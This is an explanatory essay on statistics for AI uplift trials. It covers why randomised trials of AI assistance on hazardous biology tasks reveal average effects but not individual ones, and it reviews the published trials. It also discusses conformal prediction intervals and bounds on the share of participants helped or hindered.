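# Conformal prediction intervals for individual uplift in randomised trials of AI assistance on hazardous tasks

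## What an uplift trial measures and what it leaves unknown about individuals

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to do a task with or without an AI model and compares how well they do. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. The task stands in for a step towards serious harm, such as a stage of laboratory work with viruses or the written planning of an attack. People without the model, the control arm, usually have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The trial randomised 153 people and found no significant difference between the arms in how many completed the core sequence of tasks.

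Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing definitions. RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute reserves the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the change from one version of a model to the next. According to the same paper, "uplift" suggests improvement, although the effect of a treatment can be nil or negative. Some individuals may well do worse with a model than they would have done alone.

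### Why developers and governments run these trials

Until recently, a developer could argue that a model posed little biological risk by showing that experts beat it on written tests. That argument no longer works. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the tests its staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them does not establish that the risk is high either.

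An uplift trial measures the model's capabilities together with people's ability to use them, which varies from person to person. According to the METR post, about 40% of the participants with model access in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them troubleshoot.

Developers' safety frameworks often use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger protection. One example is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework's "CBRN uplift level 1" threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. Google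 then recommends tighter security for the model's weights, and it releases the model outside the company only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming as ways to evaluate a model's risks.

Uplift thresholds tend to leave open how the help must be spread across people. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology and chemistry refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The usual analysis of a trial compares group averages, so it does not show how the help was spread. For instance, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language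 Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) calculate uplift at Amazon by comparing the average scores of plans that people wrote with a model and plans they wrote without one.

### Two results for each person, one of them never observed

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) uses the standard potential outcomes framework. In an uplift trial, this means each person has two possible results, Y(1) with AI access and Y(0) without it. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of the ITEs over a group. A trial records only one of the two results for each participant, so nobody observes the other, which is called the counterfactual.

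Testing everyone twice, with and without the model, would not show how much it helps each person without prior work on the task, because by the second test they have already done it once. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this with one group, whose members wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on the next. The second plan starts from the first, so the comparison measures how much the model helps someone improve existing work. The Amazon team calls this revisionist uplift and distinguishes it from the help a model gives someone starting from nothing.

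Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average effect without measuring any individual effect. Because chance alone decides who goes into which arm, the mean result in the AI arm estimates the mean of Y(1) over everyone in the trial, and the mean in the control arm does the same for Y(0). The difference between these two means estimates the average effect, because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means. The same is not true of medians, spreads or extremes.

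The argument also depends on compliance, which means that participants in the AI arm use the model and those in the control arm don't use one. If people in the AI arm ignore the model, or people in the control arm find one elsewhere, comparing the arms is no longer the same as comparing work done with a model to work done without one.

The table below gives invented scores for four people on a task that graders mark out of 100. It lists both potential outcomes for each person, which no real trial could observe, under two patterns of individual effects.

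| Person | Score without AI, Y(0) | "Even gains": score with AI, Y(1) | "Even gains": individual effect | "One large gain": score with AI, Y(1) | "One large gain": individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 | 30 | +10 | 90 | +70 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | +10 | 30 | −10 |
| Chloe | 60 | 70 | +10 | 50 | −10 |
| Dev | 80 | 90 | +10 | 70 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | +10 | 60 | +10 |

The average effect is 10 points in both the "even gains" and "one large gain" scenarios. In the first, the model helps everyone a little. In the second, it makes the weakest person the best and everyone else slightly worse.

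Suppose each of the four represents a quarter of a large population in a trial. Under either pattern, the control arm contains scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 in equal shares, and the AI arm contains 30, 50, 70 and 90 in equal shares. The two patterns therefore give the same means, variances and any other statistics computed from the scores in the two arms. A larger trial would estimate the two sets of scores more precisely, but it would not show which control score belongs with which AI score. Lei and Candès make the general point that the quantiles of individual effects depend on how Y(1) and Y(0) vary together, and nobody can observe both for the same person.

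Measurements from before the trial can help distinguish the two patterns. If a pre-test reliably separated the Adas from the Devs, researchers could compare the arms among the Adas alone. Adas with the model would score 30 under one pattern and 90 under the other, so their scores would show which pattern was correct. Real pre-tests separate people much less reliably.

The pairing matters for some policy purposes but not others. Suppose that only a score above 85 would be dangerous. Under both patterns, nobody reaches it without the model and a quarter of the population reaches it with the model, so comparing the two arms is enough to find how many more people become capable. But under "even gains" those people are the Devs, who were already close to 85, and under "one large gain" they are the Adas, who were far below it. That difference matters for a threshold written for novices or poorly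 resourced actors.

### An interval for an average and an interval for a person

Researchers usually report an average effect with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how far the estimate might be from the true average because the trial sampled only some people. For two arms of n people each, a 90% interval extends roughly 1.645 × √(s₁²/n + s₀²/n) either side of the estimate, where s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the scores in the AI and control arms. Both variances are 500 in the invented population, so the interval extends about 10 points either side with 25 people per arm, about 5 with 100, and about 1 with 2,500. Quadrupling the number of participants halves the width, so a large enough trial could make the interval arbitrarily narrow.

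A prediction interval is instead meant to contain the effect on one person. Suppose a huge trial has established the two lists of scores exactly, and we know nothing about a new person. That person might score 20 without the model and 90 with it, a gain of 70, or 80 without it and 30 with it, a loss of 50. Each score accounts for a quarter of its arm, and the data are compatible with any pairing, so a 90% interval that assumes nothing about the pairing has to include every combination, from −50 to +70. Enrolling 2,500 people per arm narrowed the confidence interval to a point either side, but it does not narrow the prediction interval.

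The interval is narrower for someone who took part in the trial. If a member of the control arm scored 20, only their score with the model is unknown, and the same reasoning gives an interval from +10 to +70, which is still wide but entirely above zero.

Real trials record characteristics such as education and prior experience, so they can do better than this bare case. Lei and Candès separate two kinds of uncertainty that remain. One is error in estimating the average effect among people with given characteristics, which more participants will reduce. The other is variation among people with the same characteristics, which only better measurements of those people can reduce. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical trials and warns that prediction intervals for individual effects may be substantially wider than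 confidence intervals for such averages. It is also unsafe to take an individual interval from just any statistical model. When Lei and Candès tested commonly discussed methods, including Bayesian ones, the intervals in many cases contained the true value much less often than they should have, even in smooth, simple simulations with ten or fewer recorded characteristics.

### What coverage, "distribution-free" and "exchangeable" mean

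Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the value it is meant to contain. An interval with a miss rate of α promises coverage of at least 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Writing C for the interval, the promise for an individual effect is

P( Y(1) − Y(0) lies in C ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability refers to the whole procedure of recruiting people, randomising them, computing the interval and then applying it to a person. It is also an average over people, so statisticians call it marginal coverage. Intervals that succeed for 95% of undergraduates and 70% of technicians have 90% marginal coverage if undergraduates make up four fifths of the group (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90), but that figure overstates the coverage for technicians. Lei and Candès acknowledge this limitation. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the stated coverage for every kind of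 person and still produce informative intervals, though a method may come reasonably close in practice.

A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds whatever the shape of the data, whether the scores follow a bell curve or pile up at zero. The confidence interval above has no distribution-free guarantee, because the 1.645 comes from a bell-curve approximation that can be poor when a trial is small or successes are rare. Lei and Candès prove a distribution-free guarantee for randomised experiments with perfect compliance, and it holds at any sample size.

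Conformal prediction, the family of methods behind that guarantee, still has to assume that the people are exchangeable, meaning that reordering their results does not change the joint distribution. Suppose someone shuffles the results of nine participants and a newcomer. If the newcomer's result could then be identified only by luck, the newcomer is as likely as anyone else to have the highest result (one chance in ten, ignoring ties). Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, but undergraduates and a later group of trained technicians are not. Early and late participants in a trial whose model changed halfway through are probably not exchangeable either, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such updates among the threats to a trial's validity.

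### A proposal that joins two literatures

Conformal prediction builds intervals from the errors a model makes on people whose results are known. It began as a way to predict ordinary outcomes, and statisticians have since extended it to individual effects. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) surveys these extensions. The procedures work with any machine-learning model, most target the individual effect, and all assume that participants are independent draws from one population. The review lists tighter intervals and coverage that holds within particular groups as future work.

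No published uplift trial appears to have used conformal prediction intervals for individual uplift. Researchers have mostly compared averages, and some doubt that formal statistics belong in these trials at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after piloting its protocol with volunteers, that hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how an AI system changes what people do. An interval for each participant would fall somewhere between hypothesis testing and description, because it is a formal statistical statement but does not reduce the whole group's results to a yes or no.

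Using conformal intervals in uplift trials is a proposal that combines two literatures, one on conformal prediction and one on uplift trials, which have so far had little to do with each other. The conformal prediction literature provides proofs and simulations, but nobody seems to have published how wide the intervals are on the results of a real uplift trial.

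## What the trials so far have recorded

To give each participant an interval, an analyst needs a record of that participant's arm, outcome, and what the researchers knew about them beforehand. The published trials differ widely in how much of this they recorded. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues recorded the most, so it is the natural place to look for data.

### How the laboratory trial worked

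The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. About four fifths were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

Participants worked alone on five tasks:

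- micropipetting, which means measuring out very small volumes of liquid
- cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much RNA a sample contains

Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production form the "core sequence", which models the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless, and Active Site notes that biologists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts.

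Participants chose morning or afternoon sessions. An independent statistician then randomised everyone in a single batch, separately within each session group, so that each person had a one-in-two chance of getting AI. This put 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm. Lei and Candès's guarantee for randomised experiments relies on knowing each person's chance of getting AI.

Both arms took a four-hour course on using language models before randomisation, and both could use the internet. The AI arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These were mostly OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models until GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. Everyone started together and the whole AI arm got GPT-5 at the same time, so the change did not split participants into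 earlier and later groups. However, the AI arm's results combine six weeks with one set of models and two weeks with a slightly better one.

The scorers did not know which arm each participant was in, though the participants knew whether they had AI. Participants handed in samples under a secret code, and two couriers who did no scoring mixed the samples from both arms before passing them on. Scoring errors should therefore have affected both arms alike.

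### Few people finished, but more of the AI arm got part of the way

The main outcome was completing the core sequence. With dropouts counted as failures, four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

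The table below gives the results by task. Most of the counts are calculated from the percentages, differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report. A milestone is an intermediate result that the researchers defined in advance for each task.

| Task | Succeeded, AI arm (of 77) | Succeeded, control arm (of 76) | Reached milestone, AI arm | Reached milestone, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
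| Micropipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | – | – |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 58 | 49 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 22 | 18 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 10 | 10 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 14 | 7 |
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | – | – |

The AI arm did better on every task except cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the difference there was significant among the 64 people in each arm who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The researchers used one-sided tests, which can only detect a benefit from AI. That suits a study of risk, but these tests would not have detected a task on which AI made people worse.

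Success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail. Someone who never started cloning and someone who produced one of the two required pieces of DNA both count as failures. Hong and colleagues therefore divided each of the last four tasks into ordered steps and also recorded the furthest step each person reached. This gives each participant a score from 0 to 7 for cloning and from 0 to 5 for each of the other three tasks. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached each of the 22 steps, except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model of the scores, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

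Ordered scores like these are probably the most useful outcome for studying individuals, because they distinguish many more levels of performance than success or failure does. They require the steps to come in a fixed order, and the milestones do not always fit that order. In virus production, 14 people in the AI arm succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone. The two criteria measured different properties of a sample, so people could meet the final one without meeting the intermediate one. The ordered scale for that task replaces the milestone with a lower threshold.

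The trial also recorded time to success. The AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and the median time was 31 days with AI and 45 without. There are no medians for cloning, virus production or RNA quantification because fewer than half of either arm succeeded at them. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat time to success as a sign of overall efficiency rather than speed on any one task.

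### What the pooled estimate adds

Because most tasks had so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five after the trial. In their Bayesian model, the estimate for each task draws partly on the others, and each participant has a level of skill that carries over from task to task. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all on such a task is about 86%.

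For the core sequence, the same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The two differ this much because only nine people completed the sequence, so the model relies mostly on evidence from elsewhere in the trial. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally across tasks, but less so if its effect on cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse, really is different.

Neither interval describes the range of effects on individuals. The model includes differences in participants' skill, but not differences in how much AI changes their odds of success at a given task. Including skill made the model much better at predicting results that were not used to fit it, so people who did well on one task tended to do well on others. Part of that pattern comes from the trial's rules, which required participants to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Because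 one person's five results are related, an analyst should not treat them as independent observations.

### Why the trial had less power than planned

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in a companion study predicted lower rates, 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. At the control arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

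The number of successes also depends on the threshold the researchers choose. After the trial, but before they learned who was in which arm, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the materials they had supplied made the original level unrealistic. Making the change while blind protects the comparison between the arms. But some individuals may succeed under one threshold and fail under the other, which would change their apparent individual effects.

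### The recorded characteristics predict little

The trial recorded participants' age, education, field of study, experience in biology, attitudes to AI, confidence in their own abilities, perfectionism and performance on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which might help to narrow intervals for individuals. Hong and colleagues checked how some of these related to success at cell culture, the only task in the core sequence with enough successes to analyse.

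Prior experience in biology had almost no relationship with success. The odds ratio for a difference of one standard deviation was 1.02, where 1 means no relationship. This may be because the trial recruited only novices, who differed little in experience. Nonverbal reasoning predicted success much better, with an odds ratio of 1.91.

Only 127 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the trial. An analyst who used it as a baseline would have to assume that eight weeks of work with or without AI had not affected the scores, and would have no score for many of the people who left early. Participants also filled in the "baseline" surveys in the fifth session, when they already knew which arm they were in. That hardly matters for age or education, but being assigned to the AI arm could easily have changed someone's answers about how useful AI is.

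The researchers also tested whether AI helped some people more than others with cell culture. They found no significant differences by reasoning score, biology experience or prior use of language models. This is weak evidence that the effect was uniform, because detecting a difference between two effects takes many more people than detecting one effect. For example, the estimates for prior use of language models are compatible with AI helping experienced users much less than others, or slightly more.

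### Participants often followed wrong advice

One reading of the trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and cannot easily get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that reading against transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. The November reanalysis, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concentrated on choosing the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, a part of the cloning task that people could do entirely at a computer.

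Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for this task, 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong fragments and another four had used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. In the original data, most people had appeared to fail at the bench because 56 of the 60 had requested the right fragments, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones.

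The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, since people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the bench anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able. The figure describes only the AI arm, so it is not an estimate of uplift, but it makes it hard to blame the low success rate on a lack of manual skill alone. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for cloning.

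In the reanalysis, 27 people in the AI arm who reached or came close to the "requested the correct materials" step on the ordered scale for cloning never used the right combination in their final attempt. An analyst studying individuals could adopt the stricter coding, but would need to apply it to the control arm's notebooks as well. Otherwise the AI arm would look worse simply because someone had checked its work more closely.

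Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 avoid several serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for steps like choosing fragments, where wrong advice was a large part of the problem. How many more people would finish is uncertain, because more than half of the 29 who had the right plan still failed. An interval computed from the 2025 data would describe only the effect of 2025 models.

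### Much larger effects on computer-based tasks

Models from the same period helped novices far more when the whole task took place at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI with SecureBio, reports that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, and novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

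These results conflict less with the laboratory trial than they appear to. A benchmark question contains most of the information needed to answer it, but participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, supply the right context, notice mistakes and carry out the work. An accuracy ratio can also be large because the control group's accuracy is low, so 4.16 is not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 1.42.

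The study had two cohorts with different designs. In one, 47 people with a background in science or engineering and some programming experience worked on long coding and design problems. The researchers assigned each person to one condition, so the data show one potential outcome per person, as in the laboratory trial. But this cohort had fewer people than that trial, and most of them did only one task, which gave a single result each.

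The other cohort was ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each person alternated between working with AI and without it, which is as close as any of these trials comes to observing an individual effect. With enough questions, one could estimate how much more accurate a particular person is with AI, averaged over questions of that kind, but the effect on any single question would remain unobserved.

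Alternation has drawbacks too. Zhang and colleagues switched the ten participants between conditions by a fixed rule, not at random. Something a person learned from a model on one question could also help them on the next question without it, which would make the measured uplift too small. And ten people are very few from which to predict the effect on another person, however many questions they answered.

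Zhang and colleagues also asked participants at regular intervals for their best answer so far and their confidence in it. Such records could show when in a long task the model helped or misled someone. The laboratory trial's outcomes show only how far each person got and when.

### Smaller trials, and trials of teams

Los Alamos National Laboratory published a much smaller laboratory study in 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Those with an AI model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only ten people, an effect would have had to be very large to reach significance.

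Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work on written plans. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4, and experts scored the answers out of 10. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND asked teams of three to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between plans written with and without the models of the time. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so outdated.

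RAND's trial scored each team's plan, so its 36 participants yielded 12 scores. The effect of AI on a team is well defined, but members have no separate results, which makes it difficult to construct intervals for individual uplift.

Several of the newest exercises have the same limitation. Anthropic describes three in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the published report on its tests of the model. In one, five teams of three developed scenarios for catastrophic biological attacks with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. The teams were judging for themselves how much the model had helped, and people can be badly wrong about that. In the laboratory trial, participants in the AI arm grew less confident over the eight weeks that the models were helping, while those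 in the control arm grew more confident that models would have helped.

In the second exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Every team had the model, so the exercise compares levels of expertise and cannot show directly what the model added. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, whereas the teams took 16 hours. The graders' estimates of this counterfactual ranged from 40 to 95 days, which gives some idea of how uncertain they are.

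The third exercise covered chemistry, and its control group could use only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave non-experts significant uplift over that group, and that the uplift was mostly moderate. It does not report the number of people in each group or the size of the difference, so readers cannot calculate anything about individuals. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, gives scores for a biology trial. Biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with AI, compared with 37% for those with only the internet.

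### Recent system cards rely heavily on tests without participants

Developers' latest accounts of biological risk draw on many tests of the model alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out several from OpenAI's November card that test whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent methods in computational biology and run a simulated laboratory. Turner also quotes an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas out of the model and found it weak at coming up with new threats. The biological section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, likewise lists benchmarks such as troubleshooting questions and predictions of protein function.

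Tests like these can measure a model's knowledge, but they have no participants, so they cannot measure individual effects. Developers still use them when judging how a model could affect people. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help "someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. Like OpenAI's threshold, this wording does not specify whether the model would help most such people or only a few.

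### The data available for individual intervals

Of the trials with published arm sizes, the laboratory trial has the best combination of known randomisation, blinded scoring, several outcomes per person and a reasonable number of people. Active Site has published its preregistration, analysis plan and code, but the paper's data availability statement lists no dataset of individual participants. The published tables show that 53 people in the AI arm succeeded at cell culture and that the arm's median score for biology experience was 4 out of 30, but they do not link individual scores to outcomes. Without that link, nobody outside the team can use participants' characteristics to narrow an interval.

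The table below compares the trials. "Rubric score" means marks that graders award against a list of criteria.

| Trial | Participants per arm | Outcome type | Tasks per person | Individual-level data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 77 with AI, 76 without | Binary, ordered steps, time | 5 | No dataset listed; plan and code are public |
| Zhang and colleagues, non-science cohort | 10, each in both conditions | Accuracy of answers | Many | Unclear |
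| Zhang and colleagues, science cohort | 47 in total, one condition each | Task score | Usually 1 | Unclear |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 10 in total | Laboratory performance | 1 | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biological scenarios | 5 teams of 3, all with AI | Self-rated uplift, reviewed plans | 1 per team | Summary only |
| Anthropic, crop disease | 6 teams of 2, all with AI | Expert grades, time | 1 per team | Summary only |
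| Anthropic, chemistry | Not given with the results | Rated uplift | Not given with the results | Summary only |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 in total, across two arms | Rubric score, time | 5 | Unclear |
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of 3 in total | Rubric score | 1 per team | Unclear |

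## Deciding which quantity the trial should estimate

Before unblinding the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues wrote down what its main analysis would estimate: the difference between the arms in the proportion of people who completed the core sequence. Statisticians call such a target an estimand. This one is an average effect, which is all that many decisions about AI models require. Other decisions call for a different target:

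- The average effect bears on how many more people in a group would succeed if they had the model.
- The share of people helped bears on whether the model helps many people or only a few.
- A quantile of the individual effects bears on how large the biggest gains are. The 90th percentile, for example, is the gain that only a tenth of people exceed.
- One person's effect bears on who gets the help, and on whether a particular person could have succeeded without the model.

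### The expected number of extra successes

Suppose that N people, all equally motivated to carry out a harmful task, gain access to a model. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that each individual effect is +1, 0 or −1. The number of extra successes is the sum of the N individual effects. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, however the effects vary from person to person, so

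expected extra successes = N × (p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model. A model that helps 10% of people and hinders nobody produces the same expected number as one that helps 30% and hinders 20%.

The laboratory trial's results imply 136 more successes in cell culture per 1,000 people like its participants (95% confidence interval from 18 fewer to 281 more). They imply 14 fewer successes per 1,000 in the core sequence (95% confidence interval from 99 fewer to 69 more). Intervals for individual participants would not improve either estimate.

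Individual intervals are also unnecessary if a single success would be catastrophic. When N people work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate, so for a given N it again depends only on that rate. For example, if the success rate were 1% without the model and 2% with it, the chance that at least one of 50 people succeeds would rise from 39% to 64%.

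The assumption of equal motivation matters because, if the people most likely to attempt harm differ from the rest, an analyst should give more weight to people like them. That requires average effects for different groups but does not require individual intervals. These trials also do not measure whether access to a model would lead more people to attempt harm.

The formula also counts everyone whom the model misleads as a lost success, but someone who recognised bad advice could go back to working without the model. If everyone knew in advance which way of working suited them, the expected number of extra successes would be N times the share helped, which is at least N times the average effect. Participants in the AI arm were already free to ignore the models, so the measured effect reflects any such choices they made, though novices are probably not very good at making them.

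### When the spread of effects matters

Lei and Candès argue for looking beyond averages by imagining a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. A regulator might reject it even though it helps on average. In an uplift trial, the concern is usually about the people the model helps a great deal, who may be dangerous, rather than those it hinders, who pose little danger.

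If experts agree on the score at which a plan becomes dangerous, an analyst can count the people above that score in each arm. Often they do not agree, or the policy refers to the size of the help, as OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" does. In those cases, the size of the largest individual gains matters.

A developer may also want to know who gains, for example when deciding whom to trust with a less restricted version of a model. Average effects within groups partly answer this, but estimating them requires large samples. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the odds of success was 0.94 times as large for people one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 2.27. Even a precise group average would omit the variation among people with the same characteristics, which an individual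 interval has to include.

Finally, someone may need to judge a particular success. For example, if one participant in an exercise produces an alarming plan, the developer will want to know whether that person could have written it without the AI's help. Averages can put limits on the answer but can't settle it.

### Bounds on the share of people helped

With a pass/fail outcome, everyone belongs to one of four groups: people who succeed either way, people who succeed only with the model (helped), people who succeed only without it (hindered), and people who fail either way. Write a for the share who succeed either way, h for the share helped and d for the share hindered. Then

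p₁ = a + h and p₀ = a + d.

The trial estimates p₁ and p₀, which gives two equations for three unknowns. The difference h − d must equal the average effect, but h and d can both rise or fall by the same amount without changing that difference.

They cannot do so without limit, because a has a smallest and a largest possible value. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two success rates. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. These add up to 124.1%, so at least 24.1% of people must succeed either way. Since h = p₁ − a and d = p₀ − a, the limits on a give

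max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ d ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits bounds of this kind to Gadbury and colleagues, who derived them in 2004. The bounds are sharp, meaning that each is attainable under some pairing of the potential outcomes, so no analysis of the two success rates alone can narrow them.

For cell culture, AI helped between 13.6% and 44.7% of people and hindered between 0% and 31.2%, without allowing for sampling error. The table applies the same formulas to the trial's published counts. Its last column is the share of people helped divided by the AI arm's success rate, which gives the proportion of successes in that arm that would have been failures without AI.

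| Task | Share helped | Share hindered | AI-arm successes that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 4.2% to 22.4% | 0% to 18.2% | 5% to 27% |
| Cell culture | 13.6% to 44.7% | 0% to 31.2% | 20% to 65% |
| Molecular cloning | 0% to 15.6% | 2.8% to 18.4% | 0% to 100% |
| Virus production | 6.3% to 18.2% | 0% to 11.8% | 35% to 100% |
| RNA quantification | 3.8% to 10.4% | 0% to 6.6% | 37% to 100% |
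| Core sequence | 0% to 5.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% | 0% to 100% |

When successes are rare, the share of people the model helped to succeed must be small, because it cannot exceed the share who succeeded with the model. At most 5.2% of people owed their completion of the core sequence to AI. But the bounds cannot be used to determine whether the four people in the AI arm who completed it would have done so without the models.

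Sampling error widens these ranges considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in cell culture success includes zero, and the control arm's true failure rate, which sets the upper bound on the share of people helped, could be as high as 56%. The results are therefore compatible with AI having helped nobody or more than half of people.

An analyst could get a single number by assuming that AI never turns a success into a failure. The share hindered would then be zero, and the share helped would equal the average effect of 13.6%. That assumption is hard to defend because Rodriguez and colleagues found that participants in the trial often acted on wrong advice.

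Using information from before the trial is a safer way to narrow the bounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pre-test splits people into two equal halves. In the stronger half, 80% succeed without the model and 90% with it. In the weaker half, 30% succeed without it and 48% with it. The overall rates of 55% and 69% allow the share of people helped to be anywhere from 14% to 45%. Applying the formula within each half gives 10% to 20% for the stronger half and 18% to 48% for the weaker half, which average to 14% to 34%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that splitting people into two groups is always enough to reach the best upper bound, or the best lower bound, that the recorded characteristics allow. Finding the right split is the difficult part. *What's the Harm?* (2022) provides sharp bounds on the share of people a treatment harms, and ways to allow for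 sampling error.

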